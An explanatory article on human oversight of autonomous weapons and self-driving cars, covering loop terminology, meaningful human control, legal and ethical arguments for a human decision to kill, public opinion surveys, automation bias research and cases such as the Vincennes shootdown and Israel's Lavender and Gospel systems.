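# Human oversight of autonomous weapons and self-driving cars

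## What human oversight means in a weapon and in a car

Human oversight of an autonomous machine is what people do to keep it acting as they intend. They decide what it may do, switch it on, watch it, interrupt it and answer for the result. This has become a matter of law and public argument because of weapons that, once a person has activated them, strike targets without anyone confirming the strike, and cars that carry passengers through city traffic with nobody at the wheel. Both can kill, and both meet situations their makers did not foresee. But a weapon kills when it works as intended, whereas a car kills only when something has gone wrong, and that difference affects most of the disagreement about how much human involvement each needs.

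### One attack, one drive, four moments

Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they would hit the ship. The radar finds an object, and software identifies it by comparing its speed, course and radar echo with a stored description called a "target profile". If several objects match, the software selects one to fire at. The gun then "engages" it, the military term for using force against a target.

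A self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing goes through similar steps. It perceives its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). These register a shape at the kerb, and software classifies the shape as a pedestrian. The car then plans by predicting whether the pedestrian will step out and choosing a path and speed to suit. Finally, it steers or brakes.

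People can intervene in either sequence at four moments. The first is design and approval, often years before any attack or trip. Engineers write the target profile or train the pedestrian detector, testers look for failures, and a defence ministry's lawyers clear the weapon, or a regulator (in some places the manufacturer) clears the car. The second is activation, when an officer switches the gun to automatic mode in dangerous waters, or a passenger or fleet operator starts a trip. The third is while the system runs, when a person may watch and intervene, as a sailor does by suspending fire and a driver by braking. The fourth is before each act, when a person may have to approve it. A navy can have the gun hold its fire until an operator presses a button, and some cars propose a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm.

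Human approval before each action matters far more for weapons than for cars. Attacks are separate events, so a person can approve each one, but nobody could approve every small correction a car makes, because there are many each second. The debate about weapons therefore centres on whether a person must authorise each strike, while the debate about cars centres on whether somebody must watch the road and who takes over when the system reaches its limits.

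### Approval, supervision and limits set in advance

People can control these machines in three ways. They can approve each act before the machine carries it out, supervise a machine that acts unless they stop it, or set limits before it starts. These limits specify the types of target a weapon may attack, in what area and for how long, or the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself.

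Soldiers and engineers often describe the same forms of oversight by where a person stands in relation to "the loop", the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. A person who must approve each act is in the loop, and one who supervises the machine and can stop it is on the loop. When nobody can approve or stop anything after activation, people are out of the loop, and the only control left is the limits set in advance. "Out of the loop" is slightly misleading, because somebody still chose those limits and can answer for them.

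In practice the forms of oversight overlap, with human supervision added to limits on where and how a weapon is used. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), armed forces now use weapons that pick their own targets, mostly in places where no civilians are present or where barriers keep them out. Many of these weapons stay fixed in one place, and a human operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the exception because nobody supervises them once they are laid. The harm they caused led states to restrict mines and later to ban anti-personnel mines by treaty.

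### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and the working definition in the UN talks use much the same criterion. The close-in gun in automatic mode meets the definition even though a sailor can stop it, because it needs no input from the sailor to fire. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, which is why some lawyers count a landmine as a crude autonomous weapon. A drone falls outside the definition if a remote operator makes all the decisions about targets and force, a contrast Anews drew in November 2026. On the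 ICRC's reading, a missile that only steers itself to a target somebody has already chosen also falls outside it.

A decision-support system is software that gives people information for a decision. It may flag a vehicle in hours of surveillance footage, forecast where enemy troops will move, or recommend a target. Israel's reported use of such software for targeting in Gaza has drawn the most attention. Wolf notes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that, by definition, a human operator makes the final decision.

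The gun fires if its software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, whereas a civilian whom decision-support software mistakes for a fighter dies only if a person acts on the error. How much protection that person adds depends on how carefully they check the software's output. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn the officer into a passive approver. The two kinds of system then have similar effects, even though they are defined differently.

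Armed forces set the aims of a campaign, draw up target lists and choose the means of attack, carry out the mission, and then assess the damage. Autonomous weapons are used during the mission, while Blanchard and Bruun find that decision-support software is used at several of these stages. An officer who approves a strike at the last minute may therefore be approving a choice that software influenced much earlier.

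### The rules a person has to apply

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds whoever plans or decides on an attack, with whatever weapon. Three of its principles recur throughout the debate:

- Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and never to direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects.
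- Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on it to take every feasible step to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

All three depend on circumstances that change. A hotel that houses troops tonight may hold only guests next week. The ICRC insists that people must make these judgements, and that they make them at activation, because an autonomous weapon strikes without further human input. The officer who switches the weapon on therefore has to judge in advance every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. Limits matter legally because a smaller area, a shorter period and a narrower class of targets leave fewer possible strikes to foresee.

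### Levels of driving automation

For cars, road engineers classify automated driving by who has to pay attention. They commonly use the six levels defined in J3016, a standard from the engineering standards body SAE International.

| SAE level | What the automation does | Who watches the road | Who takes over at its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or brakes in an emergency at most | Driver | Driver is already driving |
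| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task in set conditions | System | A person, when the system asks |
| 4 | Does the whole driving task in set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Does the whole driving task wherever a human could drive | System | System |

For oversight, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, commonly known as driver assistance, the driver must watch the road throughout, even when their hands have little to do. From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system. At Level 3, the person in the driving seat may look away but must respond to a transition demand, the system's request that a human take over. At Level 4, nobody needs to be able to respond, so a robotaxi can run empty.

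The levels describe a feature rather than a whole car, so one model may offer Level 3 in slow motorway traffic and Level 2 everywhere else. A poor Level 4 system and an excellent one have the same number because the levels don't measure safety.

The "set conditions" in the table are the operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system was designed for. A company might confine its cars to the mapped streets of one city, below a certain speed and never in snow. These restrictions are the road equivalent of limits set in advance for a weapon. A safety case has to show, through a structured argument backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough inside its domain. If fog puts a Level 4 car outside its domain, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot go on, such as a stop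 on the hard shoulder. The ICRC wants states to require something comparable for weapons, namely timely deactivation or, where necessary, self-destruction.

### Meaningful human control

A person can be in the loop and still have very little control, as when someone presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

That person lacks what is usually called "meaningful human control", a term that goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for controls on weapons. A British minister had just promised that weapons would "always be under human control", but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and a potentially lawful one. Article 36 asked the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to define what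 that involved. At a minimum, the group wanted operators to have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the likely effects; a person to start the attack by a positive action; and those responsible to be accountable for the outcome. It considered merely setting a mission's parameters insufficient.

Much then depends on what counts as one attack. Article 36 accepted that a single attack might include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely thought. The ICRC, which acknowledges that lawyers disagree here, treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation. On that reading, an hour of automatic fire could contain a dozen attacks, all begun when the weapon was switched on. The phrase "meaningful human control" also soon became less specific.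 *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), records people using it without the words "over individual attacks", so that it could equally mean control over a weapon or over some of its functions.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define meaningful human control. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia that keeps someone from helping a stranger in the street doesn't respond to reasons, and a brainwashed person's decisions don't come from a process of their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory from a single mind to a machine together with the people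 around it, and arrived at two necessary conditions for such control.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. It must also respond correctly if the facts change, so good results so far are not enough. An example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but was tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

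Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use who can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements, so the condition is not satisfied if a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but think its use is the commander's concern, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon.

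On a ship in open sea, the captain uses the close-in gun to destroy missiles that threaten the ship and wants it to spare everything else. The gun satisfies tracking if it fires at such missiles and would not have fired had the object been an airliner. It satisfies tracing if the captain knows what the radar can confuse and accepts that she will be answerable for any error. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each burst. In a harbour under a busy flight path, the same gun with the same software may fail tracking if its target profile cannot distinguish missiles from passing aircraft.

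With a driverless car, the relevant reasons are mainly those that society has written into traffic law, not a passenger's wish to run a red light. Tracking can depend on the car's surroundings as well as its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car unable to deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians might still remain under control in a lane that keeps them out. Tracing is satisfied if, say, an engineer or safety manager at the operating company understands the car's limits and accepts responsibility for putting it on those streets, though again nobody approves each turn of the wheel. A Level 2 car can do worse on tracing even though it has a driver, because the driver is responsible but may not understand the system or may be unable in practice to stay alert. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat whether drivers can stay alert as a question for psychological evidence.

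The conditions are still not easy to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that robots of their time would not be under meaningful human control if they started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. They also doubted that commanders would understand such weapons well enough just by following existing procedures. But they rejected the claim, which they attributed to the philosopher Peter Asaro among others, that a person must always decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the stricter view that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use. The Delft conditions also do not require the controlling human to mean well. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, so the commander is culpable but the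 victims are not protected.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still find no universally accepted definition of meaningful human control, and the UN's expert group has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would drop the term for military use. They think it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people micromanage them. They would rather have commanders state their intent and limits and delegate the rest, as they do with subordinates. This criticism has some force against Article 36's version, which requires a positive human action for every attack. It has much less force against tracking and tracing, which already allow a commander to delegate, provided that the machine responds to the right reasons and somebody who understands it will answer for what it does.

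## Arguments for requiring a human decision before killing

Many lawyers, philosophers and campaigners hold that commanders should not delegate the decision to kill a person to a machine, even if they can delegate a good deal else. They give different reasons, which would justify different forms of human involvement. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, brought most of these reasons together in a 2013 report. Campaigners still rely on them. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned of unlawful killings, weaker accountability and damage to human dignity.

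Heyns asked whether a machine could obey the law of war, and also whether using it would be wrong even if it could. Better engineering might one day remove doubts about whether machines can obey the law, but it could not answer the objection that using them is wrong regardless. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, therefore advise opponents not to rest their case on how badly machines tell soldiers from civilians, because "technological fixes" may weaken it. They prefer the argument that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield.

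### The judgement that the law requires

Proportionality is probably the hardest of the law's principles to program, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Heyns points out that a target's value also changes. A bridge may matter a great deal while an enemy column is approaching it but little once the column has crossed. Lawyers explain the rule using terms such as "common sense", "good faith" and the "reasonable military commander". If the law requires a fresh assessment of each attack, and no programmer can turn those terms into code, a person has to make the assessment.

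According to Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), the philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the law of war differs from the rules of chess because people have to interpret it. ICRC guidance, for example, treats a civilian as a legitimate target only if the civilian's actions are harmful enough, cause the harm directly and aim to help one side at the other's expense. A soldier who sees a man digging beside a road at night has to work out what the man is doing before these tests are much use. Asaro holds that the law presupposes a human being who considers the evidence, weighs rival interpretations and reaches an informed opinion. It seems to follow that even a machine that reached the right answers would not meet the law's requirements.

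The best reply is that the law binds the people behind an attack but does not fix how long before impact they must decide. A commander who launches a cruise missile at a target two hours away judges proportionality at launch, even though a school bus may arrive before the missile does. An officer who activates an autonomous weapon can likewise judge at activation, provided she can foresee what it might strike. Heyns reports that some experts would, at least at first, have commanders assess proportionality and machines do other parts of the task. He himself thought that a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, while one that had to distinguish a fighter in plain clothes from a civilian carrying a large piece of metal might not. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) draws a similar contrast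 between targeting individual fighters in a crowded city and defending a ship against incoming strike aircraft.

This reply refutes the claim that the law always requires a person to decide at the moment of firing, but it does not show that an early judgement is enough. Attackers must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which they cannot do if nobody is watching the weapon.

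Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, answers Asaro more directly. He argues that if a process consistently produced the decisions that human experts in the law would recommend, it would have to be sensitive to the considerations behind the law, so calling its results arbitrary makes no sense. He thinks people who call them arbitrary actually doubt that the machine will comply with the law. His argument works for a machine that decides correctly in every situation it will meet, which is a demanding condition. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them was also consistent, but only while the pictures fit that pattern. Still, if machines came to obey the law better than soldiers do, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks possible, some lawyers would see a duty to use them.

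### Who answers for a wrongful death

If an autonomous weapon destroys an ambulance that it has classified as an armoured vehicle, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. Had a human crew fired, investigators would look for the person who made the mistake. Heyns considered who might be responsible when a machine fires and found a difficulty with each candidate. The machine itself can't be, because it has no moral agency. Its programmers and manufacturers are numerous, and probably none of them understands how all the parts interact. Victims could sue, but often from another country, without money, and under product liability laws that courts had hardly applied to robots.

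The remaining candidate is the commander. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior answers for a subordinate's crime if she knew or should have known that he was planning it and failed to prevent it, or if she did not punish it afterwards. Heyns questioned whether commanders would understand a robot's programming well enough for a court to convict them on this basis. He concluded that if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths a weapon causes, the weapon is both unethical and unlawful. In support he cited, among others, Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007), the article best known for arguing that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine can be held responsible. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap.

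Command responsibility may be the wrong doctrine to apply, though, because it was designed for subordinates who choose to commit crimes, whereas a commander uses a weapon herself. She may be unable to predict a particular error, but she knows that the weapon can make errors nobody predicted, and she exposes everyone in its area to that risk. A court can ask whether taking the risk was reasonable or reckless, just as it can when an officer orders shelling near a town. States are also responsible for what their forces do. After Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base in Afghanistan without permission in 2012 and murdered villagers, the United States compensated the victims' families, although he had acted outside the chain of command.

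Heyns himself suggested several ways to close this gap in responsibility. States could name the responsible person before using the weapon, fit it with recorders and review the footage of every lethal use. They could also divide responsibility among several people or amend the rules on commanders. He thought a robot's digital records might allow closer scrutiny than soldiers usually get. These proposals suggest that much of the gap comes from defects in the rules, which states could fix if they wanted to. Requiring a person to approve each strike would not necessarily close the gap, because that person may take the blame for something she had little chance to check, as backup drivers in test cars have.

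A hard case remains in which a weapon has passed its tests and an officer uses it sensibly, but it still kills a family. Nobody has committed a crime. The same can happen when a shell's guidance fails, and few people conclude that guided shells are immoral. Someone who takes the responsibility gap seriously will answer that the autonomous weapon, unlike the faulty shell, selected the family, and that nobody who could be held responsible made that selection. Whether this matters depends on what makes killing in war permissible. If the target's status as a combatant is enough, then killing an enemy soldier is not wrong merely because nobody is responsible for it, but it is wrong if somebody has to take moral responsibility for each death.

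### Whether a machine wrongs the person it kills

Heyns argued that a human being must make the decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost, whereas machines "lack morality and mortality". Even if machines obeyed the law and saved lives on average, he said, it might still be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, including enemy soldiers. He added that if it is wrong, no level of technical competence could justify it.

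Another argument concerns the wrong done to the victim. Sharkey quotes Bonnie Docherty, of Human Rights Watch, who wrote that an inanimate machine could neither respect the value of a life nor comprehend its loss. In a later paper that Sharkey also cites, Heyns added that the machine reduces its target to an object, with no possibility of appealing to the enemy's humanity. The argument is roughly that killing a person with due respect requires grasping what a life is worth. A machine cannot grasp this, so it wrongs whoever it kills, even a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully shoot.

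Missiles and mines also kill without understanding what they do. Opponents of autonomous weapons usually answer that a person fired the missile, but a person also switched on the autonomous weapon. The difference is that the autonomous weapon selects which soldier to attack, and in a lot of ordinary warfare nobody makes that choice. A gunner who shells a position does not pick out the people who die there. Heyns accepted the comparison with landmines, but he counted the absence of a human decision among the reasons for banning landmines. His position is consistent, but anyone who accepts it should probably also have doubts about a good deal of long-range bombardment.

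Soldiers may not meet this standard either. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) observes that nobody requires soldiers to weigh the worth of each life, though soldiers, unlike machines, can act for the right reasons. Zając goes further and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of the soldiers who fought well in just causes ever had the understanding that Docherty asks for, and nobody could check whether they did. He thinks enemies have a right to certain treatment, which the law of war already defines, but no right to be thought of in a certain way.

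Another reply is that the victim may prefer the lower risk. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* (2024) comes close to this reply when it points out how many people imprecise weapons have left to die slowly, and suggests that autonomous weapons might even be preferable if they killed more quickly and precisely. A villager might also reasonably choose a machine that seldom errs over frightened conscripts who often do. The reply works better for civilians than for soldiers, because a more precise weapon is more dangerous to the soldier it targets.

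Part of the difficulty is the meaning of "dignity", which Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls an essentially open concept. Sharkey reports that he ties it to a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation, and that he considers mainly civilians, because soldiers know what war involves. He grants that the dread of autonomous weapons could be bad enough to violate civilians' dignity, but remotely piloted drones can cause such dread too. Zając builds on Birnbacher's work but thinks he dismissed soldiers too quickly. The law forbids killing soldiers by treachery or with needless suffering, so the way a soldier is killed can wrong him.

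*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022) points out that opponents need a property that all autonomous weapons have, no other weapons have, and always offends dignity, and that they have not agreed on one. The difficulty is clear in The Strategy Bridge's example of a drone that can switch between human control and autonomous operation. Only the operator would know which mode it was in when it killed, and so whether it had violated anyone's dignity. In a post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Pop collected statements of the dignity argument and found too little reasoning behind them. Sharkey wants a ban but does not regard dignity as the most compelling reason for one.

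The argument from mercy is harder to dismiss. A soldier may spare someone he could lawfully kill, whereas an autonomous weapon fires when the target fits its profile. Zając considers this the only dignity argument that is both valid and distinct from other kinds of objection, and he tests it on a case from the American Civil War. As the Confederates evacuated Richmond, General Grant saw their army escaping over a bridge and held back his artillery because he did not have the heart to fire on beaten men, whom he expected to capture soon anyway. Over the following week those men fought his troops again, and he worried that they would get away and become guerrillas. Zając infers that mercy usually leaves someone else worse off, and that junior soldiers, who see little of the wider battle, will on average do more harm than good by showing it. He does not think the argument can justify a ban.

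He admits that his calculation assumes the soldiers are fighting for a cause worth winning. If their cause is bad, each enemy they spare is a clear gain. Heyns worried more broadly that machines built to meet the minimum standards set for soldiers could never exceed those standards, as people sometimes do.

### Public conscience and a survey of nine countries

Opponents of autonomous weapons also appeal to the Martens clause, which goes back to the preambles of the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. In its modern form, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. Heyns reads it as prohibiting weapons that run counter to public conscience. On this reading, if the public finds it abhorrent for machines to decide to kill, the law already forbids such machines.

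Surveys can help show whether the public finds killing without a human decision abhorrent. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses, such as analysing satellite images to find supply routes, did not involve lethal force. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

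The autonomous defence system scored lowest in every country. British respondents gave satellite analysis an average of 5.08, target identification 4.67, attack suggestions 4.45 and the autonomous system 3.89. The last was the only national average below 4, the middle of the scale. Germans gave the system 4.15, Americans 4.31 and Taiwanese 5.06. Nearly a quarter of the British sample did not rate the system.

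The same people strongly agreed that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control, with the British averaging 6.13 out of 7 and the Americans 6.05. So a large majority seems to support the rule in general, while opinion on a specific system that breaks it is mixed and on average close to neutral. The wording may explain some of this difference. Jungherr and colleagues note that they described a defensive system, and that an offensive one might have met more opposition.

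Support for the six uses taken together was 0.45 points higher for each extra point of belief that AI benefits society (95% interval 0.43 to 0.47), and 0.17 points higher for each extra point of hawkishness. It was practically unrelated to principled opposition to lethal autonomy (−0.01, with an interval that includes zero). In a further analysis of the autonomous system alone, which was not registered in advance, principled opposition did go with lower support. Its standardised coefficient was −0.17 (−0.21 to −0.13), compared with 0.74 for belief in AI's benefits. Surprisingly, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favourable to military uses, perhaps because they expect adversaries to build such systems anyway. These associations come from a single survey of internet users, so they cannot show what causes opposition. The sample also leaves out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, so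 it cannot show how people in those wars feel.

This is weak support for the Martens clause argument. The survey confirms across quite different countries that people like AI least when it kills without human involvement, but it does not find the general revulsion that the argument needs. A defender of the clause can say that conscience means considered moral judgement, and that agreement with the principle is a better measure of it. But then the survey no longer settles the matter, and somebody has to decide whose considered judgement counts.

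### Easier wars and faster wars

Other objections concern how often wars start and how quickly they spread. Heyns argued that people's aversion to dying, losing relatives and killing restrains governments. A state that sends machines spares its own people much of this. Its voters may lose interest, its leaders may come to treat war as a question of money and diplomacy, and wars may become more frequent. Total deaths could then rise even if each war killed fewer people.

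Heyns considered the objection that the same reasoning would count against smart bombs, drones and anything else that keeps soldiers safe. He answered that reducing the risk to combatants is different from removing it, because a side that risks only money is hardly taking part in a war any more. Even if he is right, this is a poor argument for requiring human approval of each strike, since approving shots from thousands of kilometres away puts a drone pilot in no more danger. The claim that wars become more frequent when soldiers are safe is also very hard to test, because nobody can observe the wars that fear of casualties prevented.

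A domestic version of the worry bears more directly on who decides to fire. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders, and a government that wants to shoot demonstrators has to take that into account. Heyns feared that states would use robots against their own populations, and Zając, who rejects most of the arguments against these weapons, accepts that their complete obedience is a valid concern. He regards this as an argument about consequences that doesn't need to appeal to dignity.

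Sharkey gathers several arguments for a human decision based on the speed of autonomous weapons. These weapons could speed up fighting, and the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in ways that neither had predicted. Guglielmo Tamburrini fears that swarms could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could retaliate, which would reward striking first. A person who has to approve a response slows it down and may notice that the supposed attack is a sensor fault. But faster reaction is also one of the main reasons for building these weapons, as Heyns acknowledged, and a ship that waits for approval may not survive a real attack.

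### What accurate machines would change

Some of these objections would not apply to a weapon that identified targets and weighed civilian harm as well as a careful commander, but others still would. Different objections also require different kinds of control.

| Objection | Would accuracy answer it? | Control it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot apply proportionality | Yes | Limits that keep them out of places where civilians are at risk, or human approval there |
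| The law presupposes a human judge | No | A human decision on each attack |
| Nobody answers for errors | Partly, because there would be fewer errors | A named person who understands the weapon, under any form of control |
| A machine cannot respect a life | No | Approval of each attack on a person, or a ban on such attacks |
| A machine cannot show mercy or refuse an order | No | Approval, or supervision with enough time to hold fire |
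| The public rejects such weapons | Perhaps, where people mainly fear mistakes | Human involvement whenever AI is used to kill |
| Wars become easier to start | No | Political control over going to war |
| Fighting becomes too fast | No | Approval where time allows, and otherwise strict limits on automatic responses |

The requirement that a person approve each strike therefore has a narrower basis than its supporters often suggest. Asaro's view of law and the arguments about respect and mercy support it most directly. The argument from mercy holds only if the person has time to look at the target, and an operator who approves one every few seconds will spare hardly anyone. None of these three arguments gives much reason to have a sailor approve each shot at an incoming missile, which has nobody on board.

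In its working paper for the UN talks that August, the ICRC (2026) instead asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to confine the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers but not a hotel temporarily housing troops. Both limits are set in advance, and neither requires anyone to approve a strike. The legal argument explains these limits better than the argument from dignity, because a tank is easier to recognise than a fighter in plain clothes and remains a military objective for as long as the weapon is active. Dignity does not quite explain them, because a machine that selects a tank also selects its crew.

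## Human approval of each attack, and how it fails

Requiring a person to approve each attack protects civilians only if that person can tell when a proposed target is wrong. In a large air campaign, the person approving a strike knows about the target mainly through information from a long chain of sensors, databases, software and staff.

### From a database entry to an order to fire

A fixed building first becomes a candidate for an air strike through sensors and databases. Satellites photograph it, informants or intercepted calls link it to the enemy, and an analyst records it as, for example, a naval headquarters. The analyst sees the raw material, can compare it with older images or public sources, and in peacetime may have weeks to do so. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a target list that the United States has compiled over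 decades. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains the list, and military lawyers scrutinise it.

Software then sorts the candidates. The American military uses the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, it draws on more than 150 data inputs. It can suggest targets, rank them and help choose munitions. Staff see a ranked list and may be able to open the records behind an entry, but they can't see information that nobody recorded. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, preparing such a list could take hours in earlier wars, and people familiar with the Pentagon's review say Maven cut much of the work to minutes.

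An analyst next checks each target that staff have proposed. She sees an image, a classification and perhaps a summary of the intelligence. To verify these independently, she needs something from outside the record, such as a new photograph, a second source or a web search. Albergotti's sources say that people review planned American strikes 24 to 48 hours beforehand, and that anyone who notices an anomaly can request a detailed software comparison of satellite images. The minutes available for each target depend on how many targets there are.

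The commander who weighs civilian harm sees even less of the raw material. He has a description of the building, an estimate of casualties and advice from a lawyer. He can question his staff or ask specialists to map the civilians nearby, but he can rarely check for himself what the building is. If a school is wrongly recorded as a headquarters, his casualty estimate will be wrong too.

Finally, someone, often the same commander, authorises the strike. This person sees the location, the weapon and the time, and can confirm that the earlier checks took place but has little chance to repeat them. The decision on a planned strike can wait until the next meeting, but a mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes. By this stage, five people may have agreed on the target because they all relied on the same database entry.

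### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the usual explanation for careless approval, and it takes two forms. A person may act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). People can also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice for their own judgement when the evidence favours the machine.

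Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants identified whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

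Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle of the scale and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn infer that people who know a little about AI trust it too readily, while those who know more are better at judging when to rely on it. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds and when the adviser was described as well tested.

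But some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants had also identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft on average, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The experiment therefore shows who defers to a machine more clearly than it shows who is wrong to defer.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, come closer to measuring wrongful deference. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. For only the trials with wrong advice, the predicted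 rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The two surveys were three years apart, and many people became familiar with chatbots in between. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice, compared with 52%. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the result but say they cannot prove it. A cadet who looks at ten pictures for a little course credit is also under much less strain than an officer with a queue of targets in wartime.

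More accurate software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people committed more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Commanders want accurate software, but the people who check it may be least prepared for its rare mistakes.

### The airliner that the Vincennes shot down

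On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracks and other signals on the crew's displays. Crew members mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner's pilots did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and sailors told the captain that the plane was descending towards them. But Aegis had recorded it climbing, and the plane was transmitting a code of the kind that civilian aircraft use. With only minutes to decide, the captain fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

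The US Navy's investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed. They thought that stress and fixation on the task had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. The sailors were in a battle, expected an air attack, and interpreted what they saw to match the first identification they had heard.

Kahn and colleagues describe the case as algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of a civilian airliner. That description is probably a little too simple, because the crew had to work out the type of aircraft from its altitude and code. They misread data that were largely correct, and the captain based his decision on what they told him. Patriot missile crews made nearly the opposite mistake in 2003, when they deferred to automation that had misidentified friendly aircraft. Warning operators against trusting machines is therefore not enough. They also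 need a way to tell a good reading from a bad one while they still have time to hold fire.

### Lavender and Gospel

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Their reporter, Yuval Abraham, had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets. The two publications had already reported on Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, which marks buildings and, according to the report as quoted in The Conversation, produces targets "almost automatically".

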